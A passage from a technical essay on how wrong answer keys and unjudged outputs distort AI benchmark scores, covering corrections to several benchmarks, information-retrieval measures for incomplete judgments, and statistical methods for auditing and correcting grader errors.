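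The scores allow a better estimate of the share of questions that changed. With the revised questions and answers, GPT-5.2's score rose by 9.95 points on all the text-only questions and by 38.04 points on those where the question or answer had changed. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up 9.95/38.04, or about 26%, of the text-only questions. The same calculation gives between 24% and 29% for the other six models with reported scores.

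Every model gained about 8 to 12 points, and their order stayed the same, except that two models previously tied at 30.0% separated slightly. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first, rising from 40.4% to 48.2%, and Grok 4.1 stayed last, rising from 19.9% to 29.0%. Defects in a quarter of the questions had thus lowered all the scores without reordering the models, much as a uniform false rejection rate would.

Some of the corrections are open to argument. One concerns speculative decoding, where a small draft model proposes text and a larger target model accepts or rejects each piece. The question is what acceptance rate to expect if the same model is used as both draft and target. The original answer was slightly below 1, because the two passes use different computing routines and round differently. The revised answer is exactly 1, because the acceptance probability is the smaller of 1 and the ratio of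 two identical probabilities. The revision is right about the algorithm, but an engineer who had measured the rate on real hardware could fairly defend the original.

The estimate for physics is higher. The 86 defective questions in the table are 43% of the 202 text-only physics questions that Ansari and colleagues tested. Removing them raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing any 86 questions that a model failed would raise a score of 47.3% to 82.3%, so the gain is meaningful only if the reviewers were right about whether the model or the benchmark was at fault. Two people reviewed 84 of the physics questions from the exam, and they initially disagreed on 24. In 13 of those, one blamed the model and the other the benchmark. A third reviewer settled the disagreements. Even if all 13 had gone against the model, 73 defective questions would remain.

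### Corrections to FrontierMath and TheoPhysEval

Experts wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems, and its answer format left little room for errors in matching answers. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By the time Epoch AI published a corrected version in June, it had found errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, of which it corrected 135 and removed 12. In Tier 4, the hardest part, 19 of 50 problems needed correction or removal.

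According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, Epoch AI reported higher scores and similar rankings on the new version. That would fit the pattern in Humanity's Last Exam, but a blog is weak evidence.

Two earlier repairs show how the type of error affects the work of fixing it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 one problem had a faulty grader. Epoch AI regraded the stored answers and found that five OpenAI model configurations had solved it. A second problem had a faulty statement, so the stored answers were answers to the wrong question and Epoch AI had to run the problem again. It did so only for models that had scored above 10% on the tier, so weaker models could not gain from the repair. Two of the rerun models solved the corrected problem.

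In TheoPhysEval, GPT-6 Astra's answers prompted the corrections described earlier. The answers that matched the references at the first attempt are informative too, because the references are mostly numbers that are hard to guess, and two independent calculations that agree to several digits are probably both right. The main exception is that a model and an expert may take the same faulty formula from the literature. Some contributors had also used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes the calculations less independent.

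After the corrections, Astra had solved every problem that any other model solved. Astra's ability probably explains this, but rechecking references only where Astra disagreed with them could also contribute, because it would miss any case where another model was right and Astra made the same mistake as the reference.

### Why wrong keys matter more near the top

When most answers are wrong anyway, a few bad keys make little difference. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, a correct answer never matches a wrong key, and the grader is otherwise perfect. A system with true success rate a then scores 0.95a. The remaining 1 − 0.95a of its answers count as failures, and 0.05a of them are really correct:

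| True success rate | Score | Answers marked wrong | Share of those that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 52.5% | 5% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 24.0% | 17% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 14.5% | 31% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 6.9% | 71% |

A researcher who reads the answers marked wrong will learn mostly about the system's mistakes if it is the weakest one tested, and mostly about problems in the answer key if it is the strongest.

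Progress also looks slower than it is. If a system's true accuracy rises from 96% to 98%, its errors halve, but its score on this benchmark rises from 91.2% to 93.1%, so its recorded errors fall by only about a fifth. Correct answers alone can't take the score past 95%. A system that scores higher has matched some of the key's wrong answers, perhaps because it had seen the key.

TheoPhysEval was close to this situation. If the "several" wrong references in its key were four, Astra would have scored 45 of 50 without the corrections, and four of its five recorded failures would have been false. GLM 5.3, which solved 21 problems, would have lost credit for at most four of them, and nearly all of its recorded failures would still have been real.

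### Grading proofs against a reference

A correct final answer can rest on a bad argument. One TheoPhysEval problem requires the agent to find a probability connected with random walks and prove the result analytically, but the grading uses only three numerical coefficients. An agent that found them by simulation would get full credit. First Proof, a set of unpublished research problems in mathematics, relies on human readers to assess the argument itself. An automatic grader usually needs guidance, and the obvious options are a reference proof or a marking scheme based on one.

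Grading against a reference proof can go wrong on a problem as simple as proving that p² − 1 is divisible by 24 for every prime p greater than 3. The reference proof writes p² − 1 as (p − 1)(p + 1). These factors are consecutive even numbers, so one of them is divisible by 4 and the product is divisible by 8. One of p − 1, p and p + 1 is divisible by 3, and it can't be p, so the product is also divisible by 3 and therefore by 24. A marking scheme might give one mark for the factorisation, one for divisibility by 8 and one for divisibility by 3.

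Another proof starts from the fact that every such prime has the form 6k + 1 or 6k − 1. Squaring and subtracting 1 gives 12k(3k + 1) or 12k(3k − 1). In both cases one of the two factors after the 12 is even, so p² − 1 is divisible by 24. The proof is complete, but it doesn't factorise p² − 1 as the scheme requires or show divisibility by 8 and 3 separately. A grader that follows the scheme literally might give it zero marks.

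The same reference helps with a different output. Suppose a model writes that p − 1 and p + 1 are both even, "so their product is divisible by 8". The product of two even numbers is only guaranteed to be divisible by 4. The gap is easy to overlook because the conclusion is true, but the reference includes the missing step, so a grader comparing the two is more likely to notice it.

A reference can therefore both reduce false acceptances and increase false rejections. For code, the *SWE-Cycle* comparison described earlier found mainly the reduction in false acceptances, but that result may not carry over to proofs. An evaluator can run an unfamiliar program to see whether it works, but has to follow an unfamiliar proof line by line unless it is written in a language that a computer can check.

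The reference proof may also be faulty, even if its conclusion is right. Among the mathematics questions that Zhai and colleagues didn't accept unchanged, 59.6% had a valid answer and 65.9% had an invalid worked solution, so at least 25.5% had both. For chemistry the minimum is 37.6%. These faults don't affect scores when a benchmark grades only final answers. But a grader that used the same worked solutions to mark arguments could penalise a proof for departing from a mistake, or overlook a missing step because the reference omits it too.

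An experiment on this question would grade the same proofs with and without the reference and have mathematicians decide which are valid. It should count proofs by an unexpected route separately, because an overall figure can hide what happens to them. Take 100 invented cases: 40 valid proofs that follow the reference, 10 valid proofs that don't, and 50 flawed ones. The numbers of grading mistakes might be:

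| Type of proof | Number | Mistakes without the reference | Mistakes with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, same route as the reference | 40 | 2 | 1 |
| Valid, different route | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Flawed | 50 | 15 | 5 |
| All | 100 | 18 | 11 |

With the reference, overall accuracy rises from 82% to 89%, and the grader rejects half of the valid proofs that take a different route.

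## Scoring a system when some of its output is unjudged

A grader that rejects a valid proof because it differs from the reference treats an unfamiliar answer as a wrong one. Retrieval researchers have long done the same by counting unjudged documents as irrelevant. Since 2004, they have also developed several alternative measures, each of which makes a different assumption about those documents.

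A short list shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose a system returns five documents for a topic:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | relevant | unjudged | not relevant | unjudged | relevant |

Assessors have judged eight documents for this topic, three relevant and five not relevant. The system missed one of the relevant ones.

Under the usual convention, precision is 1/1 at rank 1 and 2/5 at rank 5, and the missed document contributes zero. Average precision is therefore (1 + 0.4 + 0)/3 = 0.467. If an assessor then read the two unjudged documents, the score would stay at 0.467 if neither was relevant. It would rise to 0.525 if only the document at rank 4 was relevant, to 0.650 if only the one at rank 2 was, and to 0.710 if both were.

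### Condensed lists and bpref

The simplest alternative is to delete the unjudged documents and score the remaining list, called a *condensed list*. Here the condensed list is relevant, not relevant, relevant. The second relevant document moves up from fifth place to third, where precision is 2/3, so average precision becomes (1 + 0.667 + 0)/3 = 0.556. This is a good estimate if the unjudged documents are relevant about as often as the judged ones around them. In the example, the estimate is too high if neither unjudged document is relevant and too low if both are.

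Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, proposed a measure called *bpref*, short for binary preference. It depends only on whether a system ranks judged relevant documents above judged non-relevant ones. With R known relevant documents for a topic, the formula is

bpref = (1/R) × the sum, over each relevant document returned, of (1 − n/R)

where n is the number of judged non-relevant documents ranked above that relevant document, counting no more than R of them. In the example R is 3. The document at rank 1 has no non-relevant document above it and contributes 1. The one at rank 5 has one above it and contributes 1 − 1/3 = 0.667. The missed document contributes nothing, so bpref is 1.667/3 = 0.556.

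This equals the condensed-list score only by coincidence. Both measures penalise the last relevant document for the one non-relevant document above it, but average precision on the condensed list divides that penalty by the document's rank in that list (3), while bpref divides it by R (also 3). With ten known relevant documents, the bpref penalty would shrink to 1/10 and the average-precision penalty would stay at 1/3. Mistakes near the top of the list therefore lower bpref only slightly when a topic has many relevant documents.

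When a topic has only one or two relevant documents, bpref depends on very few comparisons, so Buckley and Voorhees used a variant called bpref-10 in their experiments, which divides by R + 10 inside the sum. The example list scores 0.641 on bpref-10.

Unjudged documents can't change a bpref score, however many a system returns. Buckley and Voorhees state that ignoring them is valid if, at any given rank in a system's list, a relevant document and a non-relevant one are equally likely to be in the judged pool.

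### Inferred average precision

Organisers with a small budget may pool documents as usual but judge only a random sample of the pool. *Inferred average precision*, or infAP, is meant for this situation. Yilmaz and Aslam, in *Inferred AP*, use the fact that average precision is the average result of a random experiment repeated many times. Each run picks one of the topic's relevant documents at random, then picks a random rank at or above it in the system's list, and records 1 if the document at that rank is relevant and 0 if not. If the system never returned the relevant document, the result is 0. A random sample of judgments is enough to estimate the average.

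For a relevant document at rank k, the estimate of precision is

1/k + ((k − 1)/k) × (share of the documents above it that are in the pool) × (share of the judged documents above it that are relevant)

plus a small correction for cases where none of the documents above has a judgment. The document at rank 1 scores 1. Four documents stand above the one at rank 5, and one of the two judged ones is relevant. If both unjudged documents were in the pool but not in the sample, the estimate is 1/5 + 4/5 × 1 × 1/2 = 0.6, and infAP is (1 + 0.6 + 0)/3 = 0.533. If neither was in the pool, the estimate is 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.4, and infAP is 0.467, the same as ordinary average precision.

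The formula treats unjudged documents differently depending on whether they were in the pool. For those in the pool, the judged sample is a fair guide to relevance because organisers drew it from the same pool. Documents outside the pool count as not relevant. A new system's unjudged documents are often outside the pool, so infAP does little to stop it losing credit for relevant documents that nobody judged.

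### Rank-biased precision and its residual

Moffat and Zobel took another approach in *Rank-biased precision for measurement of retrieval effectiveness* (2008). Their measure, *rank-biased precision* (RBP), doesn't require a guess about unjudged documents, because researchers can report the lowest and highest scores that the judgments allow. It is based on a simple model of a reader who looks at the first document and then moves on to each next one with probability p. Rank i has the weight (1 − p) × pⁱ⁻¹, and the weights of an endless list add up to 1. With p = 0.8, the weights for the example are:

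| Rank | Weight | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | relevant |
| 2 | 0.160 | unjudged |
| 3 | 0.128 | not relevant |
| 4 | 0.102 | unjudged |
| 5 | 0.082 | relevant |
| 6 and below | 0.328 | not seen |

The lower score is the total weight of the known relevant documents, 0.200 + 0.082 = 0.282. The upper score is 1 minus the weight of the known non-relevant ones, 1 − 0.128 = 0.872. The gap between them, 0.590, is the *residual*. The two unjudged documents account for 0.262 of it, and the unseen documents below rank 5 account for the rest. If the list ended at rank 5, the upper score would be 0.544.

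A residual of 0.590 makes the score almost useless, but residuals can be much smaller. *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample run on 43 queries with a score of 0.630 and a residual of 0.016. Moffat and Zobel advised researchers to use the lower score as the result and report the residual beside it.

Average precision doesn't have such a simple interval, because it also depends on relevant documents that the system didn't return. If assessors found three more of those for the example topic, average precision would fall from 0.467 to 1.4/6 = 0.233. Counting unjudged documents as wrong therefore doesn't give the lowest possible score. *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on IR Metrics*, by Lu, Moffat and Culpepper, describes this as a general problem with measures, such as nDCG, that compare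 a list with the best possible one.

*Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents* (Fröbe, Gienapp and colleagues, 2023) gives a two-document example for nDCG. A system returns a slightly relevant document followed by an unjudged one. If no other relevant document is known, the ranking scores a perfect 1.00 even when the unjudged document is counted as irrelevant. If the unjudged document is actually more relevant than the first, it should have been ranked first, and the true score is 0.80.

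### Missing at random and missing by design

Researchers usually test these measures by deleting judgments at random from a well-judged collection. Buckley and Voorhees made 16 smaller sets of judgments for each of three TREC collections, keeping between 90% and 1% of the originals. The ranking of systems by bpref-10 stayed close to its original order (Kendall's tau above 0.9) until about half the judgments had been deleted in the noisiest collection and about three quarters in TREC-8. Rankings by average precision diverged from the original order after fewer deletions.

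Yilmaz and Aslam ran a similar test on TREC-8 and compared both measures with average precision computed from all the judgments:

| Judgments kept | Typical error, bpref-10 | Typical error, infAP | Tau, bpref-10 | Tau, infAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.070 | 0.019 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.148 | 0.027 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5% | 0.197 | 0.046 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The error columns are a harsh test of bpref, which doesn't try to estimate average precision. The two measures are much closer in how they rank systems. Still, it is impressive that infAP came within about five points of the full score with 5% of the judgments.

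In these tests, chance decided which judgments were missing. When a new system is scored on an old collection, they are missing because the system finds documents that the pooled systems didn't. Suppose a system's top results contain 100 documents over several topics. Assessors have judged 60 of them and found 30 relevant. There are at least three possible explanations for the other 40:

- The assessors ran out of time and skipped 40 documents at random. About 20 of them are relevant, and true precision is about 50%.
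- The system makes mistakes that no pooled system makes, such as favouring very short documents. Only 5 of the 40 are relevant, and true precision is 35%.
- The system finds good documents that share few words with the query. Of the 40, 35 are relevant, and true precision is 65%.

The list and the judgments could be identical in all three cases. Any measure that uses only these must then give the same score in all three, so it can be right in at most one. Condensing the list gives 50%, which is right if the gaps are random. To tell the three cases apart, researchers have to read some of the 40 documents or bring in evidence from elsewhere. In *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*, for example, Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues tried to build an unbiased set of judgments automatically from the biased ones.

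Researchers can handle some non-random gaps in the judgments if they know what caused them. If assessors skipped documents only because of their rank, the judged documents at each rank are a fair guide to the unjudged ones at that rank. *Can Deep Effectiveness Metrics Be Evaluated Using Shallow Judgment Pools?* (Lu, Moffat and Culpepper, 2017) uses rank in this way to estimate the value of unjudged documents. But a document's rank doesn't show whether the new method that retrieved it is good or bad.

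Buckley and Voorhees saw this weakness in bpref, warning that a "sufficiently novel good system" might retrieve more non-relevant documents from outside the pool and that bpref would overlook those mistakes. They thought the problem was probably small, because bpref agreed closely with average precision on all 124 TREC-8 runs they tested, even though only 70 had contributed to the pool. But average precision counts unjudged documents as non-relevant, so the agreement is reassuring only where that convention is fair. It was fair on TREC-8, where the later check by Voorhees and colleagues found few missing relevant documents, but the result is much less useful for a collection with serious gaps.

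Averaging over more queries doesn't remove the bias either. In *Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Precision*, Park assumes that every unjudged document has the same probability q of being relevant and calculates how much the average score should vary. One of his examples has 50 queries, p = 0.8 and every document from rank 11 to rank 100 unjudged. By his formula, if q is 0.5, the unjudged documents add 0.054 to the average score, with a 95% interval of about ±0.005. If q is 0.2, they add 0.021, and the difference is more than six times the margin of error. More queries would narrow the interval around each figure but wouldn't show which q was right.

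Sakai recommended condensed lists in 2007, based on experiments with random gaps in the judgments. Sakai (2009), *On the Robustness of Information Retrieval Metrics to Biased Relevance Assessments*, tested the measures with more realistic gaps, created by pooling fewer systems and taking fewer documents from each. With these biased judgments, condensed lists no longer reliably outperformed the ordinary measures, but average precision on a condensed list was still generally better than bpref or RBP.

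### How condensed lists treat new systems

A weak system's oddest mistakes are the least likely to be judged, because no other system returned those documents. Condensing the list deletes those mistakes. The effect is visible on TREC-COVID, where Thakur and colleagues had already judged the missing documents for several dense retrievers. Fröbe and colleagues used those extra judgments to check each method's predictions, but they had to rerun the retrievers, and the new runs had more unjudged results than Thakur and colleagues had reported.

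| System | Top-ten results unjudged | nDCG@10, unjudged counted as wrong | nDCG@10, condensed list | nDCG@10, all judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 22.4% | 0.652 | 0.772 | 0.735 |
| ColBERT | 17.2% | 0.680 | 0.770 | 0.734 |
| TAS-B | 41.0% | 0.481 | 0.705 | 0.555 |
| Best run from TREC-COVID's first round | 0% | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.679 |

The condensed list overrates all three new systems. The error is small for ANCE and ColBERT but 0.150 for TAS-B, which appears to beat the best first-round run when it is actually far behind. The usual convention ranks ANCE below that run when it should be above.

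On the topics where between a quarter and half of TAS-B's results were unjudged, the old convention of counting those results as wrong gave it a score of 0.597, the same score it received after people judged them. The condensed list gave it 0.875.

Fröbe and colleagues recommend a compromise in which they draw a random judgment for each unjudged document, with probabilities based partly on the pool and partly on the system's own judged results. They repeat this 1,000 times and take the most common score. This score is within about 0.01 of the true one for ANCE and ColBERT, and it correctly ranks all three systems above or below the first-round run. But it overrates TAS-B by 0.078, because that system's unjudged results were worse than its judged ones suggested.

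Condensed lists don't always overrate a system by this much. In *Corpus Subsampling* (2025), Fröbe, Parry and colleagues left one research group at a time out of the pools of several TREC tracks and scored that group's runs as if they were new. In one experiment, they deleted from the runs every document outside the remaining pool, which is nearly the same as condensing the runs. This overrated the runs by about 0.03 on two large web collections, 0.01 on Robust04 (a news collection) and 0.005 on MS MARCO. Keeping the documents and counting them as wrong underrated the runs by 0.04 and 0.07 on the web collections and by less than 0.01 on the other two, so neither method had a consistently smaller error.

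The same study also compared rankings, using the version of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to the leading systems:

| Collection | New against pooled systems, unjudged counted as wrong | New against pooled systems, condensed | All systems new, unjudged counted as wrong | All systems new, condensed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClueWeb09 | 0.930 | 0.832 | 0.565 | 0.586 |
| ClueWeb12 | 0.895 | 0.939 | 0.302 | 0.699 |
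| MS MARCO | 0.972 | 0.980 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Robust04 | 0.978 | 0.948 | 0.884 | 0.899 |

When researchers compare new systems with pooled ones, condensing helps on two collections and hurts on the other two. When all the systems are new, it never hurts and helps a lot on ClueWeb12, probably because it inflates every score and part of the error cancels out. Condensed lists are therefore safer for comparing new systems with each other than for showing that a new system beats an established one. Even then, correlations of 0.586 and 0.699 mean that many systems are ranked in the wrong order.

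### An "unresolved" verdict for benchmarks

A pass-or-fail benchmark could borrow the distinction between "judged not relevant" and "unjudged" by adding a third verdict:

- *Pass*: the output matches the reference or passes the tests.
- *Fail*: there is a reason to reject the output that doesn't depend on the reference, such as a broken regression test or a violation of a stated requirement.
- *Unresolved*: the output doesn't match the reference, but nobody has shown that it is wrong.

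A fix for pylint-4551 that fails the tests only because its function isn't called `get_annotation` would count as unresolved. The airline booking that Claude Opus 4.5 upgraded before changing would also be unresolved until somebody decides whether the written policy is the requirement. A patch that breaks a working feature would count as a failure.

With n tasks, P passes and U unresolved outputs, the lower score is P/n and the upper score is (P + U)/n. These correspond to the two ends of the RBP interval, but they are easier to compute because every task has the same weight and there is no unseen tail. If system X has 62 passes, 25 failures and 13 unresolved outputs on 100 tasks, its score lies between 62% and 75%. With 1,000 tasks in the same proportions, the interval would be just as wide. It isn't a confidence interval and doesn't include the statistical error from having a limited number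 of tasks.

Suppose system X has 62 passes and 13 unresolved outputs out of 100, so its score is between 62% and 75%. System Y has 70 passes, 27 failures and 3 unresolved outputs, so its score is between 70% and 73%. An ordinary leaderboard, which counts unresolved outputs as failures, would put Y eight points ahead, but Y's whole interval lies inside X's, so either system could be better. If adjudicators accept 7 or fewer of X's unresolved outputs, Y stays ahead, and if they accept 12 or more, X overtakes it. If they accept 8 to 11, the order also depends on how many of Y's three they accept. Adjudicators can settle the order by reading only the 16 unresolved outputs.

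The interval is only as reliable as the pass and fail judgments behind it. If 5 of X's 62 passes are false acceptances, its true score could be as low as 57%. When a benchmark's tests are lax, its passes need to be checked as well.

The more important end of the interval depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Moffat and Zobel's advice to use the lower score suits a developer who wants to claim an improvement. The upper score is the cautious choice for a safety threshold. If a policy requires extra safeguards once a model can do 70% of some set of tasks, X may already need them, even though its recorded score is 62%.

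### Dropping disputed tasks

Benchmark maintainers more often delete the disputed tasks and score the rest, which is the counterpart of condensing a list. For X, that gives 62/87, or 71%. The figure is correct only if X also solved about 71% of the 13 dropped tasks. X's true score is 64% if 2 of its 13 unresolved outputs work and 74% if 12 do, so dropping the tasks would overrate it in the first case and underrate it in the second.

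The PHYBench audit used this method. GPT-5.6-Sol's corrected score of 90.2% on 87 questions is equivalent to credit for about 78.5 questions. If the 13 dropped questions were kept as unresolved, the score on the original 100 would be between 78% and 91%. The published figure is near the top of that range because dropping questions amounts to assuming that the model would do as well on them as on the rest.

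Removing a question is right if it has no correct answer, since no system could have solved it. But a question with a wrong reference, or a task with narrow tests, may still separate good systems from bad ones. Suppose reviewers dispute 20 of 100 coding tasks because X's patches failed narrow tests. X and Y each solve 60 of the other 80. On the disputed tasks, Y has 8 conventional fixes that pass and 12 patches that don't work, while all of X's patches fail the tests. Here are two possibilities for how many of X's patches really work:

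| | 18 of X's 20 disputed patches work | 3 of X's 20 disputed patches work |
|---|---|---|
| True score, X and Y | 78% and 68% | 63% and 68% |
| Score with the original tests | 60% and 68% | 60% and 68% |
| Score after dropping the 20 tasks | 75% and 75% | 75% and 75% |

Dropping the tasks produces a tie in both cases. This hides a ten-point lead that X earned by solving problems in unfamiliar ways in the left column, and X's weakness in the right column. Telling the two cases apart requires adjudicating X's 20 patches, because the original tests can't distinguish them either.

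Disputed tasks may also be harder than the rest, as they were in the screening for SWE-bench Verified. If so, dropping them raises scores simply because the remaining tasks are easier.

Dropping unresolved outputs separately for each system is worse still, because the systems are then scored on different tasks and a vague answer hurts a system's score less than a clear mistake does. If ten of X's 25 clear failures had been outputs that no grader could settle, its score would rise from 62/87 (71%) to 62/77 (81%), even though it had solved no more tasks. With the interval, X's lower score would stay at 62% and only its upper score would rise.

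## Auditing failures and correcting the score

The interval between a system's lowest and highest possible score narrows only when somebody reads the disputed outputs. A large benchmark may produce hundreds of these for each system, and an expert may need an hour to review one. Instead of reading them all, reviewers can check a random sample of the outputs that the grader failed and another of those it passed, then estimate how many verdicts were wrong and adjust the score.

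### How to run the audit

1. Draw a random sample of each system's failures and another of its passes, and record how many outputs each sample came from.
2. Remove the systems' names and the grader's verdicts, and mix all the outputs in random order.
3. Give reviewers the task and the output without the reference. They decide whether the output meets the task's requirements and write down their reasons.
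4. Show them the reference and let them change their verdict if they can explain why. Keep both verdicts.
5. Let them answer "uncertain".
6. Have a second person judge at least part of the sample independently, and report how often the two agree.

Hiding the verdicts matters because a reviewer who knows that a batch contains only failures will look for faults. Reviewers see the reference late because someone who reads it first may assume its method is the only correct one. They still need it, because the evaluator in *SWE-Cycle* accepted more wrong programs without the reference.

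Raw agreement between two reviewers can mislead because some of it happens by chance. Suppose they give the same verdict on 85 of 100 outputs. If each calls 40% of the outputs correct, they would agree on 52% by chance alone. If each calls only 10% correct, chance agreement is 82%, so 85% is barely better than chance. The full table of both reviewers' verdicts is therefore worth publishing.

### An audit that reverses a ranking

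Suppose system A passes 640 of 1,000 tasks and system B passes 700. Reviewers read 100 failures from each and find that 40 of A's are correct but only 10 of B's. A has 360 failures, so about 40% of them, or 144, are probably correct, and its corrected score is 640 + 144 = 784. About 10% of B's 300 failures, or 30, are probably correct, so its corrected score is 730. The correction moves A from 60 tasks behind B to 54 ahead.

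The *standard error* is roughly how far an estimate would move if reviewers drew a different sample. For a share p found in n reviewed outputs out of F, it is

F × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error for A is 360 × √(0.4 × 0.6/100), or about 18 tasks, and for B it is 9. The standard error of A's lead is √(18² + 9²), or about 20, so a 95% interval for the lead runs from roughly 15 to 93 tasks. The real errors are somewhat smaller, because each sample of 100 is a large part of the 360 or 300 failures. If the reviewers had also marked 10 of A's sampled failures "uncertain", A's score would lie between 784 and 820, before accounting for sampling error.

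So far the calculation assumes that every pass was deserved. Here is what happens if reviewers also read 100 passes from each system:

| Wrong outputs found in 100 passes | A, corrected | B, corrected | A's lead | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 0, B 0 | 784 | 730 | 54 | 20 |
| A 5, B 5 | 752 | 695 | 57 | 29 |
| A 12, B 2 | 707 | 716 | −9 | 30 |

In the last row, A's lead disappears because strict grading had hurt A but lax grading had also helped it. In the middle row, A's lead hardly changes, but its 95% interval now reaches almost to zero. An audit that skips the passes leaves this extra uncertainty out of the interval without removing it. Even the first row understates the uncertainty, since if 3% of a system's passes are wrong, a sample of 100 could still contain none of them.

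### Samples that mislead

Reviewers often start with the hardest tasks, where they expect to find most of the problems. Suppose 120 of A's failures are on hard tasks and 70% of those outputs are actually correct, compared with 25% of the other 240. The total is 84 + 60 = 144 correct outputs, as before. A reviewer who sampled only the hard tasks and applied the 70% to all 360 failures would correct A's score to 892 instead of 784. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that o3 found difficult, so its error rate can't be assumed to hold for the rest of the benchmark.

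Auditing only one system is worse, because the choice of system then determines the ranking. A leads 784 to 700 if reviewers read only A's failures, but B leads 730 to 640 if they read only B's. Reviewing only failures also means that scores can be raised but not lowered.

A larger sample doesn't fix these problems. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested this on conversations in which users had rated every response, so the true averages were known. They made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled, then calculated the averages as if the samples were random. The bias remained as they added ratings, and their 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

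Uneven sampling is harmless if its probabilities are known and the calculation allows for them. The audit above covers 28% of A's failures and only 16% of its passes, but the calculation scales up each group separately. An evaluation team that reviews only what users complain about doesn't know how likely each answer was to be reviewed.

A fixed number of reviews can cover many failures once or a few failures several times. Cormack and Lynam (2007), in *Power and Bias of Subset Pooling Strategies*, studied a similar choice in retrieval using 249 topics from a 2004 TREC track. They measured power as the share of system pairs that a set of judgments could separate with statistical significance, and bias as the share that it separated significantly but in the wrong order. For the same effort, shallow judging of many topics gave much more power than deep judging of a few. They used a deep pool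 to determine the right order, so their comparison could not reveal a fault common to deep and shallow pools. The result still applies to random error. Assigning one reviewer to each of 100 of A's failures gives a standard error of 18 tasks, while assigning four reviewers to each of 25 failures gives 35. A second opinion on part of the sample is enough to show whether the reviewers themselves are the larger problem.

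### Using one set of error rates for every system

A leaderboard may add several systems a month, and auditing each one is expensive. It is tempting to measure the grader's error rates once and apply them to every score. Rearranging the earlier formula for the observed score s gives the true success rate a in terms of the false rejection rate f and the false acceptance rate g:

a = (s − g)/(1 − f − g)

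Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models. Researchers first collect a *calibration set* of outputs that both people and the grader have judged. They estimate f as the share of correct outputs that the grader rejected, and g as the share of wrong outputs that it accepted.

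The rates f and g differ from the shares that reviewers find in an audit. In the middle row of the table, 5% of A's passes are wrong, which is 32 outputs. A has 248 wrong outputs altogether, so g is 32/248, or 13%. Likewise, 40% of A's failures are correct, which is 144 outputs. A has 752 correct outputs altogether, so f is 144/752, or 19%. Using 0.40 and 0.05 as f and g in the formula would give a success rate of 107%.

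The correction is unreliable mainly when its denominator is small. With s at 0.45, f at 0.10 and g at 0.05, the formula gives 0.47, and raising g by three points lowers the result by about two points. With s still at 0.45 but f at 0.40 and g at 0.30, the formula gives 0.50, and the same change in g lowers the result by almost six points. In this second case, the correction also more than triples any sampling error in s. When f + g reaches 1, the grader accepts wrong outputs as often as correct ones, so its verdicts contain no information about ability. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore requires that the grader accept correct outputs more often than wrong ones.

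Even with a good grader, the corrected score can be unreliable if the true rate is near zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On a calibration set of 164 pairs, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of the 94 others. If it calls 10% of a large set similar, the corrected figure is 8%. If it calls 4% similar, the corrected figure is about 1%, and one more wrong acceptance among the 94 pairs would have reduced that to zero. The researchers set negative results to zero and built intervals by redrawing both the papers and the error rates 10,000 times. These intervals include the uncertainty from the small calibration set, but the method still assumes that GPT-5.4's error rates were constant over all 65,704 pairs.

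*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a case where the correction fails completely. A language model checking a deployed transaction agent for faults reported none in one batch, so there was nothing to scale up. The study also warns against mixing units. The checker recognised about a fifth of the *kinds* of fault, but its reports counted faults in single turns of a conversation. Correcting a benchmark's per-task score with error rates measured per unit test is the same mistake.

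A more basic problem with the correction is that the grader's error rates may differ for new and unusual systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one calibration set for several models assumes *judge invariance*, meaning that the grader makes errors at the same rates on all of them. In the first row of the table, f is 18% for A and 4% for B. Pooling the two systems gives a common rate of 11.5%, which corrects A to 723 and B to 791. B's lead grows from 60 to 68, although A is really 54 ahead. A correction that applies the same error rates to every system preserves their order, so it can't repair a ranking distorted by unequal false rejections.

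Correcting the score with a calibration set is still useful when a single score has to clear a threshold, or when successive versions of one model write similarly. For successive versions, one calibration set of a few hundred reviews can be used to correct many scores.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) avoids borrowed error rates by reviewing a sample of each system's own outputs. It treats the grader's verdict as a prediction of the reviewer's:

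corrected score = average grader verdict over all outputs + average of (reviewer's verdict − grader's verdict) over the reviewed sample

A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and each reviewed output is weighted by the number of outputs it represents. In the audit of A, each reviewed failure represents 3.6 failures and each reviewed pass represents 6.4 passes. Reviewers found 40 wrong failures and 5 wrong passes, so the corrected total is 640 + 40 × 3.6 − 5 × 6.4 = 752, as in the table. Kawano and colleagues explain that this is the same calculation as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians had long used.

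The formula has no small denominator, and a bad grader doesn't bias it. Inaccurate verdicts only make the correction noisier. A refined version, PPI++, deals with the noise by starting from the average of the reviewers' verdicts:

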